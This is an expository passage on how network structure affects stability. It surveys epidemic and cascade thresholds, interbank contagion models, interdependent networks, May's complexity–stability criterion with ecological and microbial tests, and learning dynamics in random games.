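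The true threshold can be much higher than the formula's if each node can fail only once. In a ring, a node that fails because of one neighbour has only one other neighbour to bring down. The reproduction factor is β/(β + μ), which is below 1 at any transmission rate, even though the formula puts the threshold at 0.5. In a large random network where every node has k links, the factor is (k − 1)β/(β + μ), and the threshold is 1/(k − 2). With 10 links per node, that is 0.125, not far from the formula's 0.10.

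*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claims that in every published model of virus spread, the network affects the threshold only through λ₁. The ring shows that this isn't exactly true, but it is a useful approximation when nodes have many links.

All of this assumes that the strength of each link, β, stays the same as nodes gain links. If each node instead divides a fixed amount of contact among its k neighbours, β is inversely proportional to k, and the reproduction factor in a regular network no longer depends on the number of links.

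### When one failed neighbour is not enough

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses a different rule, in which a node permanently changes state once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have done so. Watts had in mind people who adopt a new product because their friends have, but noted that the same kind of model covers failures in engineered systems.

Take a node with a threshold φ of 0.18.

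- With 3 neighbours, one failure is 33% of them, so the node fails.
- With 5 neighbours, one failure is 20%, so it still fails.
- With 8 neighbours, one failure is only 12.5%, and the node survives. It fails if a second neighbour does, because two out of eight is 25%.

Watts calls a node with k neighbours vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can make it fail, which requires φ to be at most 1/k. Here, nodes with 5 or fewer neighbours are vulnerable. A single failure in a large, sparse random network can start a big cascade only if enough vulnerable nodes are linked to one another.

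The reproduction factor measures this. A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a node with many neighbours, and the probability that it leads to one with k neighbours is kpₖ/z, where pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours and z is the average number. If that node is vulnerable, it can pass the failure on to its other k − 1 neighbours. The factor is therefore

(1/z) Σ k(k − 1)pₖ

with the sum running over vulnerable nodes only. The table gives its value in a large network whose links are random and whose nodes all have a threshold of 0.18.

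| Average number of neighbours | Nodes with 5 neighbours or fewer | Reproduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly all | 0.50 |
| 1 | nearly all | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 |

Large cascades can occur only where the factor exceeds 1, which happens when nodes have between about 1.02 and 5.76 neighbours on average. Below this range, nodes fail easily, but the network is too fragmented for failures to travel far. Above it, almost all nodes are connected, but most have too many healthy neighbours to fail when one neighbour does. In Watts's simulations of finite networks, the range ended at about 6.14 neighbours.

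### Rare but very large cascades

Just inside the upper end of the range, about half the nodes are still vulnerable, but most of them have few links to one another, and the largest connected cluster they form is small. A random failure seldom reaches that cluster, so nearly every cascade dies out immediately. But if the whole cluster fails, many of the remaining nodes have two or more failed neighbours and start to fail too. Once 30% of the network is down, a node with 8 neighbours has 2.4 failed neighbours on average, and two are enough to make it fail. Almost every node has a path to every other at this density, so the cascade can spread through the whole network.

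In 1,000 trials at the upper end of the range, Watts saw only one large cascade, which spread through the entire system. The failure that started it was no different from those in the other trials. A long record of small failures is therefore weak evidence that a dense network is safe. At the lower end, cascades came in all sizes, but small ones were far more common than large ones. Watts did not have the data to tell which pattern real systems follow.

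Differences between nodes can make a network more or less vulnerable to large cascades. If thresholds vary, large cascades occur over a wider range of connectivity, because some well-connected nodes fail easily. If the number of neighbours varies widely around the same average, the network becomes less vulnerable to a random failure, because the nodes that fail easily tend to have few links through which to spread the failure. In such a network, however, a failure that starts at a hub is much more likely to set off a large cascade.

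Extra links protect a node in this model because it fails only when a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed, so each neighbour matters less as their number grows. If two failed neighbours were enough to make a node fail however many it had, extra links would only add ways to fail. The protection also depends on the initial shock being small. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur whatever the threshold if enough nodes fail at the start.

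### Banks that spread their loans

A bank that lends to another loses money if the borrower defaults. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, applied Watts's approach to this kind of contagion. They simulated 1,000 identical banks, each with 20% of its assets in loans to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers. Each bank had capital worth 4% of its assets and failed when its losses exceeded that capital. Lenders recovered nothing from a borrower that defaulted.

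A bank with 4 borrowers loses 5% of its assets when one of them defaults, so it fails. With 8 borrowers, it loses 2.5% and survives, but it fails if a second borrower defaults. This is Watts's rule with a threshold of about 0.20, meaning that a bank fails when about a fifth of its borrowers default.

In each simulation, Gai and Kapadia wiped out all of one bank's assets except its loans to other banks, as a large fraud might. They counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of all banks failed. The probability of contagion peaked at about 0.8, when each bank lent to an average of 3 to 4 others. When that average was above 8, contagion occurred at most five times in 1,000 simulations, but every bank failed each time.

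The overall pattern remained when lenders recovered part of their money, although contagion became less likely. Contagion spread further when failed banks had to sell their assets, because the sales lowered the value of other banks' assets. Such sales can spread losses between banks that have never lent to each other.

The benefit of more borrowers depends on how fast a bank's total lending grows as it adds them. Gai and Kapadia show that their main results hold if total lending grows more slowly than the number of borrowers. If it grows faster, more links always raise the risk of contagion, though they consider this case implausible. They also cite evidence that real banks have about 15 links on average, which would place the financial system where contagion is rare but nearly total when it happens. This inference is rough because real banks differ greatly in size and the links in the model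 are random.

### Small losses and large losses

A network that is more stable than another after a small initial loss can be less stable after a large one. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares networks in which every bank owes and is owed the same total amount, to isolate the effect of who owes whom. Banks must pay depositors and other senior creditors first, and whatever remains goes to the banks that lent to them.

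A simplified example with five banks shows how the reversal works. Each bank has 17 in its own funds, is owed 10 by other banks, and must pay 15 to depositors and 10 to other banks. If every bank pays, each has 2 left over. Bank A now loses some of its own funds. The "split" arrangement in the table links A only to B, and the other three banks only to one another.

| Arrangement | Banks that fail after a loss of 9 | Banks that fail after a loss of 14 | Depositors' loss in the second case |
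|---|---|---|---|
| All linked | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ring | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Split | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Bank A loses 9 but can absorb only 2, so it falls 7 short. If every bank is linked to every other, the other four lose 1.75 each and survive. In the ring, one bank bears the full 7. It absorbs 2, fails and passes on 5. Two more banks fail before the remaining loss is small enough to absorb.

A loss of 14 exceeds the 10 that all five banks together have to spare, so if they share it, they all fail, whether they form a ring or a complete network. In the split arrangement, A and B fail, but the other three lose nothing because depositors bear most of the loss. The network with fewer failures is therefore not necessarily better for everyone.

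Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when shocks are small enough, the complete network is the safest and the ring the most fragile. They also prove that when shocks are large or numerous enough, the complete network is among the most fragile, while a network divided into groups that have few claims on one another is much safer. They say these results confirm a conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who had called highly connected financial networks "robust-yet-fragile".

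### Loops of loans

Banks can also harm one another before any of them defaults. If a borrower looks less likely to repay, its lenders must mark down their loans, which makes the lenders look weaker too. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) stud
ies when such losses can grow as they pass from bank to bank.

The calculation uses the leverage matrix. Its entry for banks i and j is the amount i has lent to j divided by i's equity (its assets minus its liabilities). If an entry is 0.8 and the loan becomes worthless, the lender loses 80% of its equity. When the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1, losses cannot amplify themselves without limit. When it is above 1, they may, depending on how quickly a bank's probability of default rises with its losses.

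Without loops, the eigenvalue is zero. One loop amplifies losses if the product of its entries exceeds 1. A rule that limits each loan to less than the lender's equity prevents this, but several loops that pass through the same bank can still amplify losses together. Suppose that two loops of three banks share one bank and every entry is 0.81. The product around each loop is only 0.53, but the two loops together return 1.06 times the original loss to the shared bank, even though the average bank has lent only 97% of its equity to other banks.

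Bardoscia and colleagues tested the effect of new loans using the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. Actual loans between banks are confidential, so they generated networks that matched each bank's total lending and borrowing. They began with random networks without loops and added links one at a time until every bank lent to every other. After each addition, they redistributed the loans so that no bank's totals changed. Each bank's leverage therefore stayed constant while its lending became more diversified.

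They repeated this 100 times. In some runs, the largest eigenvalue passed 1 when only 3% of the possible links existed (about 74 of 2,450). It sometimes fell back below 1 before rising above it for good. A new link raises the eigenvalue if it completes a loop, but can lower it by diverting lending from existing loops.

The simulations start from a network without loops, which makes the change look more dramatic than it would be in practice. Bardoscia and colleagues note that real interbank networks tend to have a densely linked core, which already contains many loops. If every bank had the same leverage, the eigenvalue would equal that leverage in any network, as in the earlier case of reinforcing links with a fixed budget. Spreading a fixed amount of lending more evenly would then not make the network less stable. But leverage was uneven. From 2008 to 2013, the most exposed 5% of European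 banks had lent at least 2.5 times their equity to other banks. In the simulations, these high exposures did not destabilise the network at first because it had no loops.

### What ecology contributed to banking

In 2011, Haldane and May brought the ecological result into this debate with *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, which compared financial networks with food webs and with networks that spread disease. They argued that regulators had paid too little attention to the stability of the whole system, and used deliberately simple models to draw lessons for policy. According to Collins's *Banking as an ecosystem*, they suggested stricter requirements for banks whose failure would endanger many others. They also saw merit in keeping banks different from one another and in dividing the system into modules to contain cascades.

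The physicist Neil Johnson objected that such models were too simple to guide policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports that he wanted rigorous statistical validation first and asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux replied more favourably in the same issue of *Nature* that it was essential to use what was already known about network structure when studying systemic risk in banking.

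Johnson's objection is strong if the aim is to predict a crisis or set a bank's capital requirement. May's threshold does not carry over directly to banks, because it relies on positive and negative effects that largely cancel, and the entries of a leverage matrix are never negative. Bardoscia and colleagues show that in a large random network of banks, the largest eigenvalue approaches the average leverage, so σ√(nC) plays no part. The more general point, that a system can be unstable even when each bank looks sound, does hold in the banking models, but for reasons specific to banking.

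### Networks that depend on one another

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Buldyrev and colleagues, models two networks of this kind. Every node in one network depends on a partner in the other, and both partners fail if either does.

The cascade starts when a randomly chosen share of the nodes in the first network fails. In the model, any node cut off from its network's largest connected cluster also fails. The failed nodes' partners in the second network then fail, which cuts off more nodes there, and those nodes' partners in the first network fail in turn. This continues until no more nodes are cut off.

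If the links within each network are random, a short calculation gives the outcome. Let k be the average number of links per node within each network, q the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share that still works at the end. The chance that a node has no link to a working node in its own network is e^(−kP). A node in a single network works if it survived and has such a link, so P = q(1 − e^(−kP)). In the coupled pair, its partner must have one as well:

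P = q(1 − e^(−kP))²

The table gives the solution for k = 4.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail at the start, and disappears when 75% do. The pair collapses when about 39% of its nodes fail at the start, with nearly a third still working just before the collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

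More links within each network still help. With k = 8, the pair survives until about 69% of the nodes fail. The danger comes from the dependencies between the networks, because each one gives a node another way to fail without giving it another source of support. Hubs also offer less protection than in a single network, since a hub fails if its partner does, and that partner may have very few links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wider spread in the number of links per node makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, whereas it makes a single network less vulnerable.

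Links between networks can also carry excess load, as when one power grid supplies another during a shortage. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), by Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, examines this with simulations and an approximate calculation. A few links to a neighbouring network reduce a network's largest cascades, because the neighbour can absorb some of the excess. With too many links, large cascades become more frequent again, because the neighbour passes on its own excess more easily and each new link adds load to the system as well as capacity. The risk to an individual network is therefore lowest at an intermediate number of links.

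That number is not the safest for the system as a whole, because the added load makes the largest system-wide cascades bigger. Networks with more capacity also cause larger cascades in those with less, which gives each operator a reason to build more capacity than its neighbours.

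## Beyond the threshold, and whether ecosystems obey it

May's criterion gives the point at which an equilibrium becomes unstable, but not what happens afterwards. Past that point, disturbances in his linear equations grow for ever, which no population can do. In a real system something eventually limits the growth, and the system may then settle at a different equilibrium, keep fluctuating or lose some of its parts.

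A single part is enough to illustrate the first of these outcomes. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x + a·sin(x)

Near zero, sin(x) is almost equal to x, so a small disturbance grows if a exceeds 1. With a = 0.5, zero is the only equilibrium, and it is stable. With a = 1.5, zero is unstable, but there are two new stable equilibria, at about +1.5 and −1.5. After a small disturbance, the system moves away from zero and settles at one of these, a short distance away.

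### From one equilibrium to very many

Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, studied what happens when n parts become unstable together. Their model is

dxᵢ/dt = −d·xᵢ + fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a smooth random function with mean zero, so the push on a part varies irregularly with the state of the whole system. Near any equilibrium, the model reduces to May's, with every part linked to every other. The interaction strength σ is the typical slope of the random functions. The result depends on m = d/(σ√n), and May's equilibrium is stable when m is above 1.

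They counted the equilibria with the Kac–Rice formula, a standard tool for counting the solutions of random equations. Here it gives the average number of equilibria as the average absolute value of the interaction matrix's determinant, divided by dⁿ. With one part, this is the average of |d − b|/d, where b is the slope of the random push. If b never exceeds d, the average is exactly 1, because b has mean zero. If b sometimes exceeds d, the average is higher. For many parts, random-matrix theory gives the average absolute determinant.

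The outcome is abrupt. When m is above 1, the average number of equilibria tends to 1 as n grows. When m is below 1 and the parts' effects on one another are independent, it is about

√2 · e^(nΣ), where Σ = (m² − 1)/2 − ln m

| σ√n / d | 50 parts | 100 parts | 200 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 106 | 7,900 |
| 1.5 | 840 | 500,000 | 170 billion |
| 2 | 11 million | 93 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ |

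Doubling the number of parts roughly squares the average number of equilibria. That average is over random draws, and Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko left open how far a typical system departs from it when m is below 1.

Positive pairing leaves this threshold at m = 1, although the elliptic law would put the threshold for a given random matrix at σ√n(1 + ρ) = d. The results are compatible because the random push in this model also changes the damping. When m is above 1, the push adds to the damping at the single equilibrium, which offsets the effect of pairing.

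Most of the new equilibria are unstable. A system that always moves downhill on a landscape must end up in a valley, which is a stable equilibrium. The number of valleys also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the total number of equilibria. But a landscape requires the members of each pair to affect each other equally, which is rarely true of species. Without this symmetry, the system need not settle at all. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud suggested that the number of stable equilibria no longer grows exponentially once the effects are asymmetric enough. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko could not confirm this, because their method for counting stable equilibria works only in the symmetric case.

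Both May's model and this one keep the interactions fixed over time. *May-Wigner transition in large random dynamical systems* (Ipsen, 2018) studies the opposite extreme, where interactions fluctuate so fast that their values at each moment are independent of the last. For independent effects, the condition for stability in this model is σ²(n − 1)/2 < d, where σ² now measures the strength of the fluctuations. The damping needed therefore grows in proportion to n instead of √n. A single stable equilibrium at each moment no longer guarantees stability, because the equilibrium keeps moving.

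### Chaos in random neural networks

In 1988, the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found a case in which a large network never settles. Their model neurons follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(g·xⱼ)

where the Jᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and +1, so no neuron can send an unlimited signal. The gain, g, sets how steep the rise is.

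When all the neurons are close to rest, tanh(g·x) is almost equal to g·x. The eigenvalues of the links then fill a disc of radius g, and the resting state becomes unstable when g exceeds 1, which is May's threshold again. Beyond it, tanh levels off and keeps the activity within bounds, but a very large network becomes chaotic instead of settling into a new resting state. Its activity never repeats, and two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially until they no longer resemble each other.

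Their argument assumes a large network, in which each neuron receives the sum of many nearly independent signals. This sum behaves like random noise, and its statistics must match those of the signals the neurons produce. When g is below 1, the only consistent solution is no activity. When g is above 1, the network sustains a signal that gradually loses all correlation with its own past, even without outside noise.

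Chaos and the explosion of equilibria appear to be closely related. According to Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko, Gilles Wainrib and Jonathan Touboul found in 2013 that, close to the threshold, the number of equilibria in this neural network grows at essentially the same exponential rate as in the table above. Wainrib and Touboul's analysis was partly heuristic, but the two models use quite different non-linear functions, so the agreement suggests that the transition does not depend on the details of the model.

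### When parts can die out

Neurons in this model can fluctuate for ever, but a population that falls to zero is gone. Sinha and Sinha, in *Evidence of universality for the May-Wigner stability theorem for random networks*, simulated species that change from one generation to the next and can die out. If a species has abundance x and the others' combined influence on it is I, they first compute y = x(1 + I). The next abundance is

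y·e^(r(1 − y))

If y is zero or negative, the species disappears for good. Without links, every species survives, but its abundance may be steady, cyclical or chaotic, depending on r. The simulations therefore do not assume an equilibrium, as May's result was often criticised for doing.

Most simulations started with 100 species and ran for 10,000 generations, and Sinha and Sinha averaged the results over 5,000 random networks. Many species died out at first, and then the losses almost stopped. For large networks, the number of survivors did not depend on the initial number of species. The surviving fraction varied as 1/(nCσ²), so doubling the connectance halved the number of survivors. May's criterion uses the same product, nCσ², and this scaling means that its value for the surviving network is about the same however large the original community was.

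The agreement is less exact than it looks. When Sinha and Sinha plotted the surviving fraction directly against σ, it fell as a power of σ that depended on connectance. They obtained the power of 2 from the distribution of influences on a species instead. The match may also have a simpler explanation. A species dies as soon as the total influence on it falls to −1, and the typical size of that influence is proportional to σ√(nC) whether or not any eigenvalue has crossed zero.

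### Links that change the equilibrium

Meena, Hens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* that May's random interaction matrix leaves out a systematic pattern. Under May's approach, an epidemic and a gene network with the same links would have statistically identical matrices. So would two equilibria of the same system, even if only one of them is stable.

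The epidemic model of the previous section is an example. With recovery at rate 1, transmission at rate 0.1 and k links per node, the largest eigenvalue of the healthy state is 0.1k − 1. Once k exceeds 10, a second equilibrium appears, in which a share p = 1 − 10/k of the nodes is infected. At this equilibrium, the self-damping is 0.1k and each link has a strength of 0.1(1 − p), or 1/k. The total influence on a node is therefore 1 for any k, and the largest eigenvalue is 1 − 0.1k.

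| Links per node | Healthy state, largest eigenvalue | Share infected at the second equilibrium | Second equilibrium, largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.2 | none | – |
| 12 | +0.2 | 17% | −0.2 |
| 20 | +1.0 | 50% | −1.0 |
| 50 | +4.0 | 80% | −4.0 |

The same links that destabilise the healthy state make the infected state more stable, which is undesirable. With 50 links per node, most nodes are already infected, so one more infected neighbour makes little difference, and a node that recovers soon catches the infection again.

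Meena and colleagues derived the interaction matrix for a broad family of models, in which each node is driven by its own dynamics and by the sum of pairwise effects from its neighbours. In this matrix, damping and link strength scale as powers of a node's number of links, with exponents that depend on the type of dynamics. They checked this scaling in 35 combinations of model and network, using seven models that included epidemics, gene regulation and power grids.

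They found three classes of system. In the first, a large network cannot be stable. In the second, its stability depends on the parameters. In the third, a network is always stable, whatever the parameters, if it is large enough and its nodes vary enough in how many links they have. This does not refute May's result, which assumes that links have random signs and do not weaken as the network grows. In the third class, as in the epidemic, damping grows faster than the influence of the links. The 35 matrices also came from model equations rather than measurements of real systems.

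Even in this family, adding nodes can make a network less stable. Dawn, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Origins of Instability in Dynamical Systems on Undirected Networks* that an outlier always determines stability when all links have the same sign. The outlier's pattern may cover the whole network or be concentrated on the nodes with the most or fewest links. In one example, nodes have 10 links on average, but the best-connected node has 53 in a network of 200 and 179 in a network of 1,500. If each link reduces a node's damping by 0.1, their formula requires a basic damping above 5.3 in the smaller network and 17.9 in the larger one. The larger network needs more damping because it has larger hubs, although the average number of links is the same.

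### The equilibrium may not exist

May assumed an equilibrium with every species present. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues, 2018) examines how likely such an equilibrium is. It uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the equilibrium abundances are the solution of a set of linear equations. That solution can include negative abundances, but an equilibrium is feasible only if every abundance is positive.

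A short calculation shows why this is a problem for large communities. Let every species have a growth rate and self-damping of 1, and let R be σ√(nC) for the interaction coefficients. Each equilibrium abundance is then 1 plus the sum of the influences from other species. If its variance is v, the variance argument given earlier leads to

v = R²(1 + v), so v = R²/(1 − R²)

At R = 0.5, the standard deviation of abundances is 0.58. Abundances in a large community are close to normally distributed, so each species has about a 4% chance of a negative abundance. In a community of 100 species, the chance that all abundances are positive is therefore 1.4%. That chance rises to 33% at R = 0.4 and 93% at R = 0.3. Most such communities therefore lose their full equilibrium long before R reaches May's threshold of 1.

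Dougoud and colleagues proved that if R stays fixed as the number of species grows, the chance of a feasible equilibrium falls to zero, even with the growth rates most favourable to feasibility. If links weaken faster than 1/√(nC), random communities with balanced effects and positive growth rates have feasible equilibria, and these are also stable.

This objection does not make complexity safer, because Dougoud and colleagues show that May's criterion still holds for random communities whose equilibrium is feasible. Feasibility is therefore a further condition, and usually a stricter one. Soon after May's work, the ecologist Alan Roberts reported simulations in which feasible systems were more often stable when they had more species. But he did not examine how the chance of being feasible changes with size, so we can infer little from his result about how many large communities can exist.

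### Networks shaped by survival

Ecological communities form over time, as species arrive and those that cannot persist disappear, rather than being drawn at random all at once. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* reports that May's early critics also complained that his matrices left out plant diversity and a realistic feeding structure. Even in a model that starts with random interactions, the surviving species are not a random sample. Dawn and colleagues cite work by Baron and others showing that the eigenvalues of the survivors' interaction matrix do not follow the usual pattern for random matrices.

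May accepted that real communities are not random. As Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) note in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, he later described his theory as a baseline for finding the non-random features that keep real ecosystems stable. The species that survive together can form a stable network that a random draw would almost never produce. This does not show that complexity is harmless, because such networks may become stable by losing species, as they did in Sinha and Sinha's simulations.

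### Persistence without stability

A community can also lose local stability, the kind May studied, without losing species, as with the bounded oscillations in the earlier model with delays. Roy, Barbier and colleagues (2020) showed in *Complex interactions can create persistent fluctuations in high-diversity ecosystems* that chaotic fluctuations can last for extremely long times in models of diverse ecosystems whose conditions vary from place to place.

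May's criterion is still relevant where steadiness matters, as in a fishery that needs a similar catch every year. It is a poor guide to extinction, which depends on how large the fluctuations become and whether a species can return from elsewhere after dying out locally.

### A test on 116 food webs

Jacquet and colleagues ran what was then the largest test of May's prediction on real ecosystems. They collected 116 published food webs from seas, fresh water and land, each with between 6 and 54 species or groups of species. All came from Ecopath, a method used in fisheries management that estimates each group's biomass, how much it eats and what it eats. The data for these estimates came from sources such as trawl surveys, though some came from similar models or general formulas.

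The researchers calculated the interaction matrix from the feeding data, assuming equilibrium and Lotka–Volterra dynamics, rather than measuring it by disturbing ecosystems. For example, suppose a predator has a biomass of 1 tonne per square kilometre, eats four times its biomass a year and takes half of its food from a prey with a biomass of 10 tonnes per square kilometre. The predator's effect on the prey is −4 × 0.5 = −2 per year. If the predator turns a fifth of its food into new biomass, the prey's effect on it is 0.2 × 2 × 1/10 = 0.04 per year.

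Ecopath does not measure self-damping, so Jacquet and colleagues set it to zero. They then calculated the largest real part of the eigenvalues, which equals the self-damping a web would need to be stable. In May's random networks, this value is σ√(nC). In the real webs, it was unrelated to the number of species, connectance or interaction strength. Adding self-damping in proportion to biomass did not change the result.

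In an earlier version with 119 webs, published as *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2013), the number of species and connectance each explained less than 1% of the variation in stability. Interaction strength explained 5%, and May's σ√(nC) explained 7%. The last two figures are statistically significant, so "no relation" slightly overstates the result, but the relation is far too weak to predict how stable a particular web is.

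One reason might be that links are weaker in complex webs, as May had expected and the data show. In the earlier version, the number of species and connectance together explained 39% of the variation in interaction strength. But weaker links cannot be the whole explanation, because a relation between complexity and stability appeared when Jacquet and colleagues rearranged the webs while keeping n, C and σ the same.

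Every rearrangement removed the concentration of strong links near the bottom of the real food webs, and most also removed at least one other feature.

| Feature removed in addition | Variation in stability explained by complexity |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2% |
| the positions of strong and weak links | 0.6% |
| the pairing of predators' and prey's effects | 20% |
| the large number of weak links | 64% |

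The weak links mattered most for stability. Real webs had many weak links and a few very strong ones, and this unevenness increased with the number of species. When Jacquet and colleagues replaced the link strengths with normally distributed ones, complex webs became clearly less stable than simple ones. The pairing of opposite effects, which raises May's threshold, had the second-largest effect. Part of this pairing comes from how the webs were converted to interaction matrices, since the conversion calculates the prey's effect on the predator from the predator's effect on the prey.

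This need not contradict Allesina and Tang's finding that weak links can destabilise a predator–prey network. Their result concerned large networks, whereas small modules of two to five species often determined the stability of these much smaller webs. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that random-matrix theory may still approximate large ecosystems well enough. If the calculated matrices are accurate, their test shows that May's formula fails for food webs of this size and resolution.

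Other evidence from food webs is mixed. According to Jacquet and colleagues, a study of 21 soil webs also found no relation between complexity and stability, while another study of 21 webs found a weak positive one.

### What microbiome data reveal

Microbial communities have many more species than these food webs, but their interactions are harder to observe. In 2022, Yogev Yonatan and colleagues estimated how complex such communities are without reconstructing their networks. They measured which species were present in each sample and in what proportions, then inferred an effective connectance from how these proportions changed between samples with different sets of species.

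They applied the method to microbes from different parts of the human body and from sponges in different places. In both groups, communities with more species had a lower effective connectance. May's criterion would explain this trade-off if instability had removed communities that were both diverse and densely linked. But the data do not show this removal happening, so the trade-off could have another cause.

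Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, estimated how close communities are to the threshold. In their model, species compete with random strengths, help one another or do neither, and random changes in the environment affect each species separately. Their parameter g corresponds to σ√(nC)/d, so the equilibrium becomes unstable at g = 1. As g approaches 1, disturbances spread further through the community, and species' abundances become more strongly related, some positively and others negatively. They could therefore estimate g from how widely these relationships vary.

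For microbes from seawater, rivers, lakes and glaciers, Calvo and colleagues obtained values between 0.93 and 0.97. In the human gut, the average was about 0.86 for healthy people, 0.77 for people with ulcerative colitis and 0.74 for people with Crohn's disease. Two separate groups of healthy people did not differ significantly. Shuffling each species' abundances between people largely removed the differences between the groups, so the abundances of individual species alone do not explain those differences.

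The values near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem. The formula assumes that the community is stable, so it can never return a value above 1, and it compresses large differences into a narrow range. For a community of a given size, nearly doubling the spread raises g only from 0.93 to 0.97. Calvo and colleagues acknowledge that species may also rise and fall together because they respond to the same environment. Their model leaves this out, so this effect would make a community look closer to instability than it is. The difference between healthy and diseased guts is better supported, but it is a difference in measured associations, and the conclusion that healthy guts are closer to instability is inferred from the model.

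### An experiment with bacteria

In 2022, Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues ran an experiment that, unlike these studies, changed a community's complexity to see what would happen. They grew communities of up to 48 species of bacteria in the laboratory, setting the number of species and supplying more nutrients to make interactions stronger. They then measured the abundance of each species over time.

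With few species or weak interactions, all the species survived at steady abundances. As the number of species or the interaction strength increased, some species died out, but the rest remained steady. With further increases, the abundances fluctuated without settling. Theory had predicted this order. It also agrees with the calculation for random communities above, in which a feasible equilibrium for all the species usually disappears well before the threshold for instability. Gore told MIT News that the boundary between these regimes can be used to predict when a population will lose stability and start to fluctuate.

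This is the most direct evidence that complexity can destabilise a living community, because the researchers themselves changed the conditions and observed the fluctuations. It supports the predicted sequence more strongly than it supports May's exact formula. The formula assumes that helpful and harmful effects balance, but bacteria that share food tend to compete.

Under the same conditions, the communities that fluctuated kept more species than those that settled into a stable state. A later study, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025), found that fluctuating communities were also easier for new species to invade.

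## Agents that learn from one another

Agents that learn change how they respond to one another, unlike the species, banks and neurons of the previous sections, which follow fixed rules. Suppose two delivery firms each choose between two roads every morning. If one firm starts using the north road more often because it is quick, that road becomes slower for the other firm, which shifts south. This changes which road is better for the first firm. Each firm's best choice changes as the other adapts, so they form a feedback loop even if neither knows the other exists.

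### Games and Q-learning

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A player's strategy is the probability with which it picks each action. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

Q-learning, which the first section mentioned, gives each action a score, Q. In the version that matters here, the agent updates every score in every round:

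new Q = (1 − α)·Q + α·r

Here r is the action's average payoff against the others' current strategies, and the learning rate α is the weight given to the newest result. The agent then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The exploration rate T sets how much the agent keeps trying actions that look worse. If one action's Q is 1 point higher than another's, the agent picks it 7.4 times as often at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as often at T = 1, and 1.2 times as often at T = 5.

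### Exploration as self-damping

Take an agent with two actions, and let u be the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. When u is zero, the agent picks both equally often. If the learning rate is small, the two rules above combine, in suitable units of time, into

du/dt = −T·u + (r₁ − r₂)

If the payoffs are equal, u returns to zero at the rate T. This is the simplest law of return from the first section, with the exploration rate as the self-damping. The other agents affect u through the difference in payoffs, r₁ − r₂. With more than two actions, the same equation holds for any pair of them.

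Suppose two such agents play a game in which both earn 1 if they pick the same action and 0 otherwise. Near u = 0, the difference between one agent's payoffs for the two actions is half of the other's u, so the eigenvalues are −T ± 0.5. Below T = 0.5, a slight shared preference for one action grows until both agents mostly pick it. This instability is useful because it lets the agents learn to coordinate.

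In the coin game from the first section, with a payoff of 1 for winning, the eigenvalues are −T ± 0.5i. The players therefore settle whenever their exploration rate, T, is positive, and can cycle indefinitely only if T is zero.

### Random games

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how often learning settles in games with many actions. They gave each of two players 50 actions, drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. The players used experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists use to describe how people learn in games. Galla and Farmer's version is equivalent to the Q-learning above, with an exploration rate of T = α/β, where α is the rate of memory loss and β is the "intensity of choice". Players with long memories have a small α and therefore little damping.

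The outcome depended on T and on the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Strategies settled when memories were short and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. When memories were long and the payoffs were unrelated, the strategies cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme case, a player would use an action often for a while, and then the probability of choosing it would fall as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets.

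Galla and Farmer note that learning parameters estimated from experiments with people lie near or inside the chaotic range. However, most of those experiments used games with few actions. Galla and Farmer also conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method, but they simulated only one learning rule, which is not enough to establish this.

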